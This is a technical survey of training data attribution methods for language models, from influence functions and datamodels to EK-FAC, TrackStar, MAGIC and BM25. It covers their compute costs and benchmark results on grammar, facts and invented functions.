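Damping, early stopping and the starting point accounted for most of the gap. In a small two-layer transformer trained on text, early stopping contributed the most.

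Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of starting from the finished model and minimising

(difference from the finished model's predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)²

The middle term raises the loss on z, so the model unlearns the example, while the other terms keep everything else as it was. The researchers removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the resulting changes in test loss, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

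| Network | Retrained from the original starting weights | Trained further from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 removals per network, but the PBRF figure is the highest for every network. Its lead is smallest for LeNet, at 0.52 against 0.25. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small network that had not finished training. But their test was easier, because they tested only the 100 most influential images and retrained from the weights where training had stopped.

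Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and Grosse and colleagues adopted the same target for large language models. But using the PBRF weakens the causal claim, because a high score means only that the finished model would change if it unlearned the example and kept its other predictions. A model that had never seen the example might have learned the same behaviour from other texts, or settled on a different solution.

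In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead define an example's effect as what changes when they replay the same training run exactly but leave the example out of one update. This definition does not require training to reach a minimum, but estimating the result without a replay still involves a straight-line approximation. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights, the rank correlation between their best estimates and actual replays was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. In tests on small image classifiers, the estimates were also worse for examples that came early in training, because errors had more steps to build up.

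### Telling an effect from chance

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a leave-one-out experiment that compares one run with the example and one without it cannot separate the example's effect from random variation between runs.

Suppose that removing a document raises the query loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Experimenters would need about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. They can reduce the number of runs by giving each pair the same starting weights and data order, but the test still takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of this kind on GPT-2 small. Measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 models each trained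 with one example missing.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that accounts for the randomness of training. A dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and an example's influence would be the change in that distribution when the example is absent. One can measure the change in the output's mean or variance, or the distance between the two distributions.

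These measures can disagree. Suppose every training run gives the answer "yes" a probability of 50% when a certain example is in the data, but without that example half of the runs give it 0% and the other half 100%. Removing the example changes every model's prediction but leaves the average the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case when they fitted curves to a small set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

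They conclude that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy", and that influence functions can approximate the change in distribution even when they fail to predict a single retrained model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, tracking an example's effect through every step of training eventually gives the influence function, apart from a component in the flat directions. The proof assumes that training runs long enough to settle into a minimum, but the loss can have more than one. Noise can't explain every failure, because the regression with one example involves no randomness and the influence function still misses the effect of removing that example.

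A distribution describes the models that a training procedure tends to produce, but a developer may want to know why one particular model behaved as it did.

### Examples that matter only together

Suppose the regression dataset contains two copies of the example. Removing either copy leaves the other, so training still ends at (1, 2) and the model still predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both changes the prediction from 1 to 0.

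Adding examples leads to the opposite error. Starting with no data, adding either copy raises the prediction by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but adding both raises it by only 1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies this double counting as a general problem with adding up scores, and proposes an extra term for each pair of examples in a group. With these terms, the method predicted the results of retraining without a group substantially better than earlier influence methods did on six combinations of dataset and model. Near-copies also cause trouble when researchers look for the most influential group by taking the examples with the highest individual scores. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, this shortcut ignores how examples interact.

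Influence functions treat a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects. In the example with the mean, the 3 has an influence of zero because it equals the mean, so the predicted effect of removing both the 3 and the 6 is still −0.75. The remaining values, 1 and 2, have a mean of 1.5, so the true change is −1.5, twice the prediction.

Even so, the sums can be useful for comparing groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of related examples from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The predicted effects were usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also constructed cases where the predicted ranking would be wrong, and could not fully explain why it was so accurate on real datasets. The result may not extend to neural networks, where Bae and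 colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became much worse as they removed more examples.

### Datamodels

With enough computing power, one can learn the effects of examples from retraining itself. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many networks on random subsets of a dataset, recorded each network's output for one query, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

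predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the examples in the subset

The fitting procedure also penalises large weights, which sets many weights to zero. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. The output was the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and average actual outputs was above 0.99, so the average output here was very nearly a sum of separate contributions from the training examples.

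The formula also worked for groups that the researchers chose deliberately. Its ranking of the effects of removing between 10 and 1,280 images had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ranking. For about half of the test images, the researchers used it to find a set of fewer than 200 training images whose removal would make the network misclassify the test image on average.

Each of these networks took only 17 seconds to train. At $35,000 a model, 300,000 runs would cost more than $10 billion.

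The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. Suppose the two copies of the regression example are in a large dataset whose other examples don't affect the prediction for (1, 0). The output is then 1 if a subset contains at least one copy, and 0 otherwise. If each subset contains half of the data, the best fit without the penalty gives each copy a weight of 0.5. These weights correctly predict that the output drops by 1 when both copies are missing, but they also predict a drop of 0.5 when only one is missing, although the output doesn't change. If each subset contains 90% of the data, each weight is only 0.1, because the other copy is usually present. The predicted drop is then 0.1 for removing one copy, which is close to the actual drop of 0, but only 0.2 for removing both, when the actual drop is 1. How much of an output is attributed to one example therefore depends on which other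 examples might also have been missing.

### Grading an attribution method

Random subsets can also be used to test methods that need less compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining. The tester trains models on random subsets and records each model's output on a query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over many queries.

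The sum runs over the examples that remain, so each score is now the amount that an example adds to the estimate and has the opposite sign to the removal effect. For the four numbers in the mean example, the influence scores are −0.5 for the 1, −0.25 for the 2, 0 for the 3 and +0.75 for the 6.

| Numbers in the subset | Actual mean | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 1, 3 | 2.0 | −0.50 |
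| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 1, 6 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 2, 6 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 3, 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 |

The LDS compares only the order in which the two columns rank the subsets. That order is the same, so the score is a perfect 1, even though the influence function underestimated the effect of removing the 6 by a quarter.

Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the LDS, far fewer than a datamodel needs. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the LDS considers only average outputs, so it misses examples that mainly affect how much outputs vary between runs. It also barely tests predictions about removing text that appears many times. If a dataset contains ten copies of a passage, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand draws. A method can therefore earn a high score and still be wrong about what the model would do without the passage.

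## How influence is estimated in a model with billions of weights

The influence formula multiplies the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient. In a large language model, the Hessian is far too big to store, let alone invert. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its Hessian has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes up more than a petabyte at four bytes per entry.

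The training gradients are the other obstacle. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and a full search needs one for every training example. Grosse and colleagues point out that calculating them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining.

An older method, LiSSA, avoids storing the Hessian by refining an estimate in small steps. It often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

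### EK-FAC: two small tables in place of the Hessian

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) does most of the heavy computation only once per model. It treats each layer separately and leaves out the Hessian entries that link weights in different layers.

When a token passes through a layer, let a be the list of the layer's inputs and g the list of slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The slope for the weight that connects input j to output i is then gᵢaⱼ. EK-FAC uses a version of the Hessian, called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, that never has negative curvature. In a language model, each of its entries is the average product of two weights' slopes, provided that the researchers sample the next token from the model's own predictions when they calculate g. For the weight from j to i and the weight from l to k, the approximation is

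average of (gᵢaⱼ × gₖaₗ) ≈ average of (aⱼaₗ) × average of (gᵢgₖ)

This assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to its output gradients. The right-hand side needs only two tables, A for pairs of inputs and S for pairs of output gradients. Each is 4,096 by 4,096, with 33.6 million entries in total. They also make the inverse easy to apply. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, its product with the inverse Hessian is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

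The eigenvalue correction partly corrects the error from the independence assumption. The eigenvectors of A are directions among the inputs, and each eigenvalue is the average squared input along its direction. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S describe the output gradients in the same way. Pairing every input direction with every output direction gives 16.8 million directions for the weights, and the uncorrected method, K-FAC, estimates the curvature along each by multiplying the two eigenvalues. Suppose one token has a squared input of 1 and a squared output gradient of 0.1, and another has 7 and 0.9. The averages are 4 and 0.5, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 2, but the average of the actual products, 0.1 and 6.3, is 3.2. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average product along each one directly.

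The correction also helps with long passages, whose gradients are sums over many tokens. The curvature grows in proportion to the number of tokens if their contributions are unrelated, but with the square of that number if they are identical. For a 512-token passage, the curvature is therefore 512 times larger in the identical case than in the unrelated one. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were unrelated, then measure the corrected curvature on the gradients of whole passages. Storing the corrected values takes another 16.8 million entries, which brings the total to three times the number of weights in the layer. The extra work may not always be worthwhile, as *Under the Influence* reports no clear benefit from the correction in its experiments, which applied K-FAC to compressed gradients.

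Grosse and colleagues then set the damping to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. If the average is 1, a curvature of 3.2 becomes 3.3, which changes little. In a nearly flat direction, a curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.101, so the inverse multiplies the gradient there by about 10 instead of 1,000. Without damping, noise in flat directions could dominate the score.

After fitting the curvature, the researchers multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature once, then took the dot product of the result with each training gradient. They used two methods to reduce the computation. One was to examine only the 10,000 passages that best matched the query's words, but this misses cases in which a model generalises between texts that share few words. The other was to process many queries together, so that they had to compute each training gradient only once. To fit the queries in memory,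 they compressed each query's gradient matrices to rank 32, which reduced the numbers stored for the example layer from 16.8 million to about 262,000.

They used this method on models with up to 52 billion weights, searching at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. The scores can be split into contributions from each layer and each token of a training passage. But a token's contribution doesn't measure the effect of deleting it, because the token's gradient also depends on the words around it.

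### Gradient similarity and TracIn: no curvature

The cheapest gradient method leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. As in the kernel theory of fine-tuning, a training step on example z lowers the query loss by roughly

η × (gradient of the query) · (gradient of the loss on z)

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products at several checkpoints of a training run to estimate how much the training steps on z changed the loss on the query.

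In the regression example with input (1, 2) and target 5, the first three steps from (0, 0) raise the prediction for (1, 0) to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. With a checkpoint before every step, TracIn credits the example with 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. This is the example's true effect, because the weights would not have moved without it. If there are two copies of the example and training runs to the end, TracIn credits each copy with 0.5, although each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. TracIn divides up the changes that happened in a run and does not estimate what would have happened without an example.

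TracIn also ignores the effect of later training on an earlier change to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step of gradient descent removes a tenth of what remains of that change. After 20 steps only 12% of it is left, but TracIn still counts the full change.

Some texts, especially long ones, have large gradients and so rank highly for many unrelated queries. Dividing each gradient by its norm turns the dot product into a cosine similarity and removes this advantage.

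### TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar: compressed gradients

A gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing one for each of 365 million passages would take nearly six million terabytes. Without stored gradients, each new query requires computing them all again.

Random projection makes gradients small enough to store. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that has far fewer rows than columns, so each number in the shorter vector is a randomly weighted sum of the original entries. Dot products between gradients stay approximately the same, but they get noisier as the projected vectors get shorter.

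TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score, projects the whole gradient and then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It builds a table R of the products between their entries, summed over the training examples, and scores an example by

(compressed query gradient) · R⁻¹ (compressed training gradient)

R is small enough for a computer to invert because it has only as many rows as a compressed gradient has numbers. TRAK can average over several models or checkpoints to improve accuracy, but each one requires its own set of gradients.

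Reducing the example layer's weight gradient from 16.8 million entries to 4,096 takes a projection matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra avoids this by compressing the layer's inputs and output gradients separately, before combining them into a weight gradient. It uses two random 64 by 4,096 matrices, with about 524,000 entries in total. One reduces the inputs to 64 numbers, and the other reduces the output gradients to 64 numbers. Multiplying each number in the first set by each number in the second gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

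TrackStar combines several of these ideas. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used it to search all 160 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, for the influences on an 8-billion-weight model. For every passage and query, the method does the following:

- It computes the gradient of the loss, which for a query covers only the words of the answer.
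- It divides each entry by that weight's typical gradient size, which the optimiser recorded during training.
- It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a two-sided projection like LoGra's.
- It applies a curvature correction estimated from both training passages and queries.
- It scales the result to length 1, so the dot product of two results is a cosine.

Queries often share a template, such as "is located in the following country", so their gradients have large components in common. These components would raise the scores of passages that merely resemble the template. Including the queries in R corrects for this by reducing the weight of about 1,000 of these components.

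The index for C4 took up 87 terabytes. Results were still improving with longer compressed gradients when the researchers ran out of memory, so the compression probably discarded useful information. Because TrackStar's scores are cosines, they rank examples but do not predict how much the loss would change if an example were missing.

### SOURCE and MAGIC: following the training run

EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished weights, so they can miss examples that mattered early in training and that the model now fits well. Other methods follow an example's effect from the step in which it occurred to the end of training. For plain gradient descent, the effect of leaving z out of one step is roughly

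η × (gradient of the query) · M (gradient of the loss on z at that step)

where M is the product of (1 − η × Hessian) over all later steps, with 1 standing for the identity matrix. M describes how later training shrinks, enlarges or redirects the change. TracIn in effect sets M to 1.

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few checkpoints and an approximate Hessian for each segment, rather than a full record of training, but it is less accurate if the model changes a lot within a segment.

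Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the effect of later steps without approximating the Hessian. They give every training example an adjustable importance of 1, so the final output becomes a function of these numbers. The method then works out how the output would respond to a small change in each one:

- It trains the model with a fixed random seed and data order, and saves enough intermediate states to reconstruct the run.
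- It computes the query's gradient at the final weights.
- It goes backwards through training, and at each step calculates how the importance of every example in that batch affected the query.
- It adds up each example's contributions over all the steps.

This gives an exact influence function for that run, apart from rounding errors. But using it to estimate the effect of removing an example still means extrapolating along a straight line. In the regression example, if w is the importance of the training example, the model's prediction for (1, 0) after three steps is 1 − (1 − w/2)³. The slope at w = 1 is 0.375, so the estimated drop is 0.375, whereas removing the example lowers the prediction by 0.875. The gap is usually much smaller when an example is one of thousands. Ilyas and Engstrom found that errors grew with the share of the data removed.

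For each query, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as the training run. It also needs smooth training, meaning that a slight change in an example's importance must not change the outcome abruptly. Many standard training recipes fail this condition, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't estimate the influence of the data used in those steps.

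The optimiser also complicates methods that follow training. Deng and colleagues note that many of these methods assume plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW scales its steps using running averages of past gradients and their squares, so leaving out one example also changes the size of later steps. Their method, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in these averages as well as in the weights. MAGIC can also handle AdamW, because its saved states include the averages.

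### DABGO: training on the output

The influence formula gives the same number if the query and the training example are swapped, because the Hessian is symmetric. Researchers can therefore estimate how a training passage affects an output by training on the output and measuring how the loss on the passage changes.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DABGO for estimating how much a training passage influenced an output. The method trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. The steps are smaller for weights that matter more to the training data in general, which limits unrelated damage. A passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. If the losses are 3.1 and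 3.4, the score is 0.3.

DABGO answers a query without computing a separate gradient for each training passage, but it needs two passes over the whole corpus. Its score is an absolute value, so it does not show the direction of the effect, and a passage gets 0.3 whichever copy has the lower loss. In the researchers' tests on models based on GPT-2, training in both directions usually worked better than training in one. The larger of their two corpora had 230 million tokens, and they consider the method impractical for corpora of hundreds of billions.

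### Matches in words, activations and exact text

Search engines have long used BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare ones. In a collection of C texts, a typical formula for the weight of a word that occurs in c of them is

log((C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5) + 1)

BM25 gives a word that occurs in 100 of a million texts a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them a weight of 0.7. It takes little compute. It also needs no access to the model, so it returns the same passages for a query whether or not the model learned from them.

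Similarity of activations does depend on the model. It shows which training texts the model represents in much the same way as the query. Li and colleagues used a measure of this kind to predict where emergent misalignment would appear. For one token in each of two texts, with layer inputs a and a′ and output gradients g and g′, the dot product of the weight gradients is

(a · a′) × (g · g′)

Activation similarity is related to the left-hand factor but leaves out the other, which measures whether the two texts push the layer's output in the same direction. The sentences "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" produce identical activations just before the last word, because the preceding text is the same. But training on one sentence makes its last word more likely and the other's less likely. A method based only on activations would treat the false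 sentence as strong support for the true one.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. It searches a sorted index of the training text for the longest matches, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. This takes seconds even for trillions of tokens, but it requires access to the training data. The institute publishes that data for its OLMo models, but most companies don't publish theirs.

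An exact match proves that the words were in the training data, which is useful for checking a quotation or suspected copying. It does not prove that the matching document had any effect, because the same sentence may appear on thousands of other pages, or the model may have learned the fact from paraphrases. A document with no match may still have had a strong influence, since OLMoTrace would miss a translation of the passage.

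Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, but that a further training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the fact more than a step on BM25's did.

### Software and computing costs

Several free libraries now implement these methods. Kronfluence provides K-FAC and EK-FAC, and LogIX works with compressed gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It can also trace behaviour that has no fixed correct answer. The model writes several replies, another model scores how strongly each shows the behaviour, and the GRPO loss over the group is the query.

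In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared methods on one Nvidia B200 processor. They trained each model on 512 sequences of 128 tokens and attributed its loss on 64 other sequences. The times below exclude training.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, compressed | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
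| TrackStar | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |
| SOURCE | 846 s | 28,026 s | Not enough disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 s | Not enough memory | Not enough memory |

Some of these differences come from the software. The EK-FAC times are for dattri-LLM and the others are for Bergson. Bergson's own version of EK-FAC with full gradients took 4,560 seconds on the 1.5-billion-weight model. The number of queries also matters because MAGIC repeats its backward pass for each one, so it compares much better when there is only one.

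Quirke and colleagues reduced the computation by combining a set of biosecurity questions into a single query. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to trace its performance on the questions to individual training tokens. LoRA reduced the computation further because it required gradients only for the added matrices. Developers who download a model such as Llama or Qwen usually get only the final weights, so they can apply MAGIC and SOURCE to their own fine-tuning but not to the original pretraining.

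Liu and colleagues also tested the speed of compressed EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using 512 sequences of 512 tokens each. Four Nvidia H200 processors handled 5.6 sequences per second. At that rate, searching 160 billion tokens would take about 21 months, although a long search would spread the time spent fitting the curvature over more text.

The table below summarises what each method needs. The last column gives the largest model researchers applied the method to, and the data they used, in the work described here as of 2026, excluding speed tests.

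| Method | What it needs from the model | Training runs | Work on the data | Largest model and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Final weights | One | A gradient for each example searched | 52 billion weights, 10 million sequences |
| Gradient similarity, TracIn | Final weights or several checkpoints | One | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint | 8 billion, 160 billion tokens (one checkpoint) |
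| TRAK | One or more sets of weights | One or several | A compressed gradient for each example and set of weights | 8 billion, 19.6 million sentences |
| LoGra | Final weights | One | A compressed gradient for each example | 8 billion, 19.6 million sentences |
| TrackStar | Final weights and optimiser averages | One | A compressed gradient for each example | 8 billion, 160 billion tokens |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | One | Gradients and curvature for each segment | 1.5 billion, 512 sequences |
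| MAGIC | Saved training states and the exact data order | One, retraced for each query | All the data in the run | 7 billion with LoRA, 130 million tokens |
| DABGO | Final weights | One, plus 20 short steps per query | Two loss calculations per example and query | GPT-2 type, 230 million tokens |
| BM25 | Nothing | None | A word index | Any model, 160 billion tokens |
| Activation similarity | Final weights | One | One forward pass per example | 32 billion, fine-tuning datasets |
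| OLMoTrace | Only the output | None | An index of the full text | 32 billion, trillions of tokens |

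## How well attribution methods do when the true cause is known

An attribution method always returns a ranking, even when the top-ranked texts did not influence the output. To check the ranking, researchers need cases where they already know the cause. They can create such a case by removing certain texts before pretraining and confirming that an ability disappears. They can also teach a model something invented, which it could have learned only from their documents.

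### Removing grammar and facts from the training text

*Under the Influence* describes a large test of the first kind. The researchers picked four properties of English grammar. For each one, they trained two models from scratch, one on all the text and one on the text without the sentences that had that property. They then tested both models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

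The researchers used between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text and GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million weights. These results are for the largest model.

| Property | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence | Accuracy with all the text | Accuracy without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
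| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Removal brought accuracy close to chance or below it, except for quantifiers. The filter may have missed too many of the quantifier sentences, since it caught only 78% of them in a manual check.

The researchers next took the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They scored sentences from a sample of five million by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. This subtraction should isolate the property. The table shows the share of each method's ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property.

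| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

BM25, which only matches words, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. Word matching was almost certain to do well here, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and the researchers had counted every sentence with a reflexive pronoun as a target. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on "which" questions and worse on the other two properties.

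The amount of training text made a large difference only for reflexive pronouns. Over the same test pairs, K-FAC's top results included 7,279 sentences with a reflexive pronoun for the model trained on 68 million tokens, and 4,448 for the one trained on 5.6 billion. For the other properties, the number was between 16% and 33% higher for the model trained on more text.

Most of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were still relevant to the grammar. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun agrees with "boy". Such sentences may be real causes. *Under the Influence* cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who removed influential sentences that their grammar filters had not matched. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

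Facts were harder to trace. The researchers trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences supporting facts the first had learned. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they removed every sentence that mentioned both places, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if its name was fairly rare in the corpus. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. At best, 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

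These rates are still far above chance, because the text the researchers removed for all the facts together made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia sentences. In K-FAC's top ten, 66% of sentences mentioned just one half of the fact. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. These fragments probably rank highly because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

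The answer key for facts may also be unreliable. The full model alone got 261 of the facts right, but the filtered model alone got another 158 right. Filtering may have helped with some of the 158 by removing competing answers, since a model trained on little text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the researchers also trained the two models on data in different orders, and trained each only once. Many of the 261 differences could therefore be due to chance, in which case the test penalised methods for missing sentences that were not the cause.

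K-FAC's success on grammar may also come partly from resemblance rather than causation. For reflexive pronouns and "which" questions, it found the target sentences almost as often when removing them had not turned a right answer on the test pair into a wrong one.

In ordinary use, there is also no matching incorrect sentence whose influence score can be subtracted. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, quantifiers and "which" questions, but much worse for the other two properties.

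### Teaching a model invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For their benchmark, CATT, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on documents about invented functions. Each function has a new name and always returns the same new symbol, so the model can't know the answer from pretraining. The documents include tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The test questions use wording and inputs that don't appear in any of these documents.

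The researchers taught a model 50 functions, using between 1 and 50 documents for each. If N documents teach a function, a method's recall is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N. Random guessing would give a recall of 0.02.

| Documents per function | TRAK | EK-FAC | Gradient dot product | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
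| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Part of TRAK's decline comes from compression. Its recall fell less, from 0.97 to 0.51, when the researchers kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000. BM25 had an easy task because the function's name appears in the question and, among the documents, only in those that teach the function.

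Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document, a single line with the same wording and answer as the test question but about a different function. EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06 and TRAK's fell to zero, while BM25 still scored 0.96. In a second task, the documents taught sorting rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one queue and the rest to another. EK-FAC averaged 0.19 and BM25 again scored 1.00.

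Some of the decline in recall could come from the model training on each document fewer times. Without distractors, training always lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50. A low score for each of 50 documents may also not be a mistake, since the other 49 would make up for the loss of any one. But a user who wants to know where the model learned the function would still not find the documents.

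### Why the evidence disappears

Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens and traced much of the problem to the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, and an alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). Their slopes with respect to the weights are related by

slope of −log p = (1 − p) × slope of −log(p / (1 − p))

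To see why, let s be the raw score the network gives the correct token before it converts scores to probabilities, and let p be the resulting probability of that token. The log-odds equal s minus a term that depends only on the other tokens' scores. Raising s by a small amount therefore lowers the negative log-odds by the same amount, however confident the model is, but lowers the cross-entropy by only (1 − p) times that amount.

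The cross-entropy gradient is half the log-odds gradient at p = 0.5 and a hundredth of it at p = 0.99. This is sensible during training, because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts. But in attribution it understates the evidence, because the tokens that state a fact are often ones the model has learned to predict well. The influence function gave the perfectly fitted regression example a score of zero for the same reason.

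Averaging over the document dilutes the evidence further. If a crucial token with p = 0.99 would contribute 1 to the score under the log-odds loss, it contributes 0.01 under cross-entropy. In a document of 240 tokens, about the usual length in CATT, it adds only 0.00004 to the average. An irrelevant token with p = 0.5 keeps half its gradient, so a few such tokens can easily outweigh the crucial one.

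One document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, although it taught the sorting rule in question. Within that document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the item names, not to the queues the items went to.

### Two repairs

The first fix is to compute the training documents' gradients using the negative log-odds. The second is to average the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, usually ten. The next table shows the recall of the plain gradient dot product in the hardest version of the function task, which has distractors and 50 documents per function.

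| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

For the six methods to which both repairs applied, the two together raised average recall by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the gradient dot product). The sorting rules remained difficult. EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55 on them but was still far below BM25.

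Choosing the top ten tokens also corrects a simpler bias towards short documents, such as the distractors, which had about 12 tokens each. Averaging favours them because it divides the total score by the length. With distractors, averaging the log-odds scores over all tokens gave the gradient dot product a mean recall of 0.05, while summing them gave 0.85. For EK-FAC, the figures were 0.18 and 0.99. Much of the second repair's benefit in this test may therefore come from removing the effect of length.

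High recall shows that a method finds the right documents, but not that it can predict what the model would do without them. Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark for tracing facts to the passages that support them, by removing each method's highest-ranked passages and retraining the model. At the largest removal, the log-odds repair increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both repairs together increased it from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points, so the log-odds repair accounted for most of the gain.

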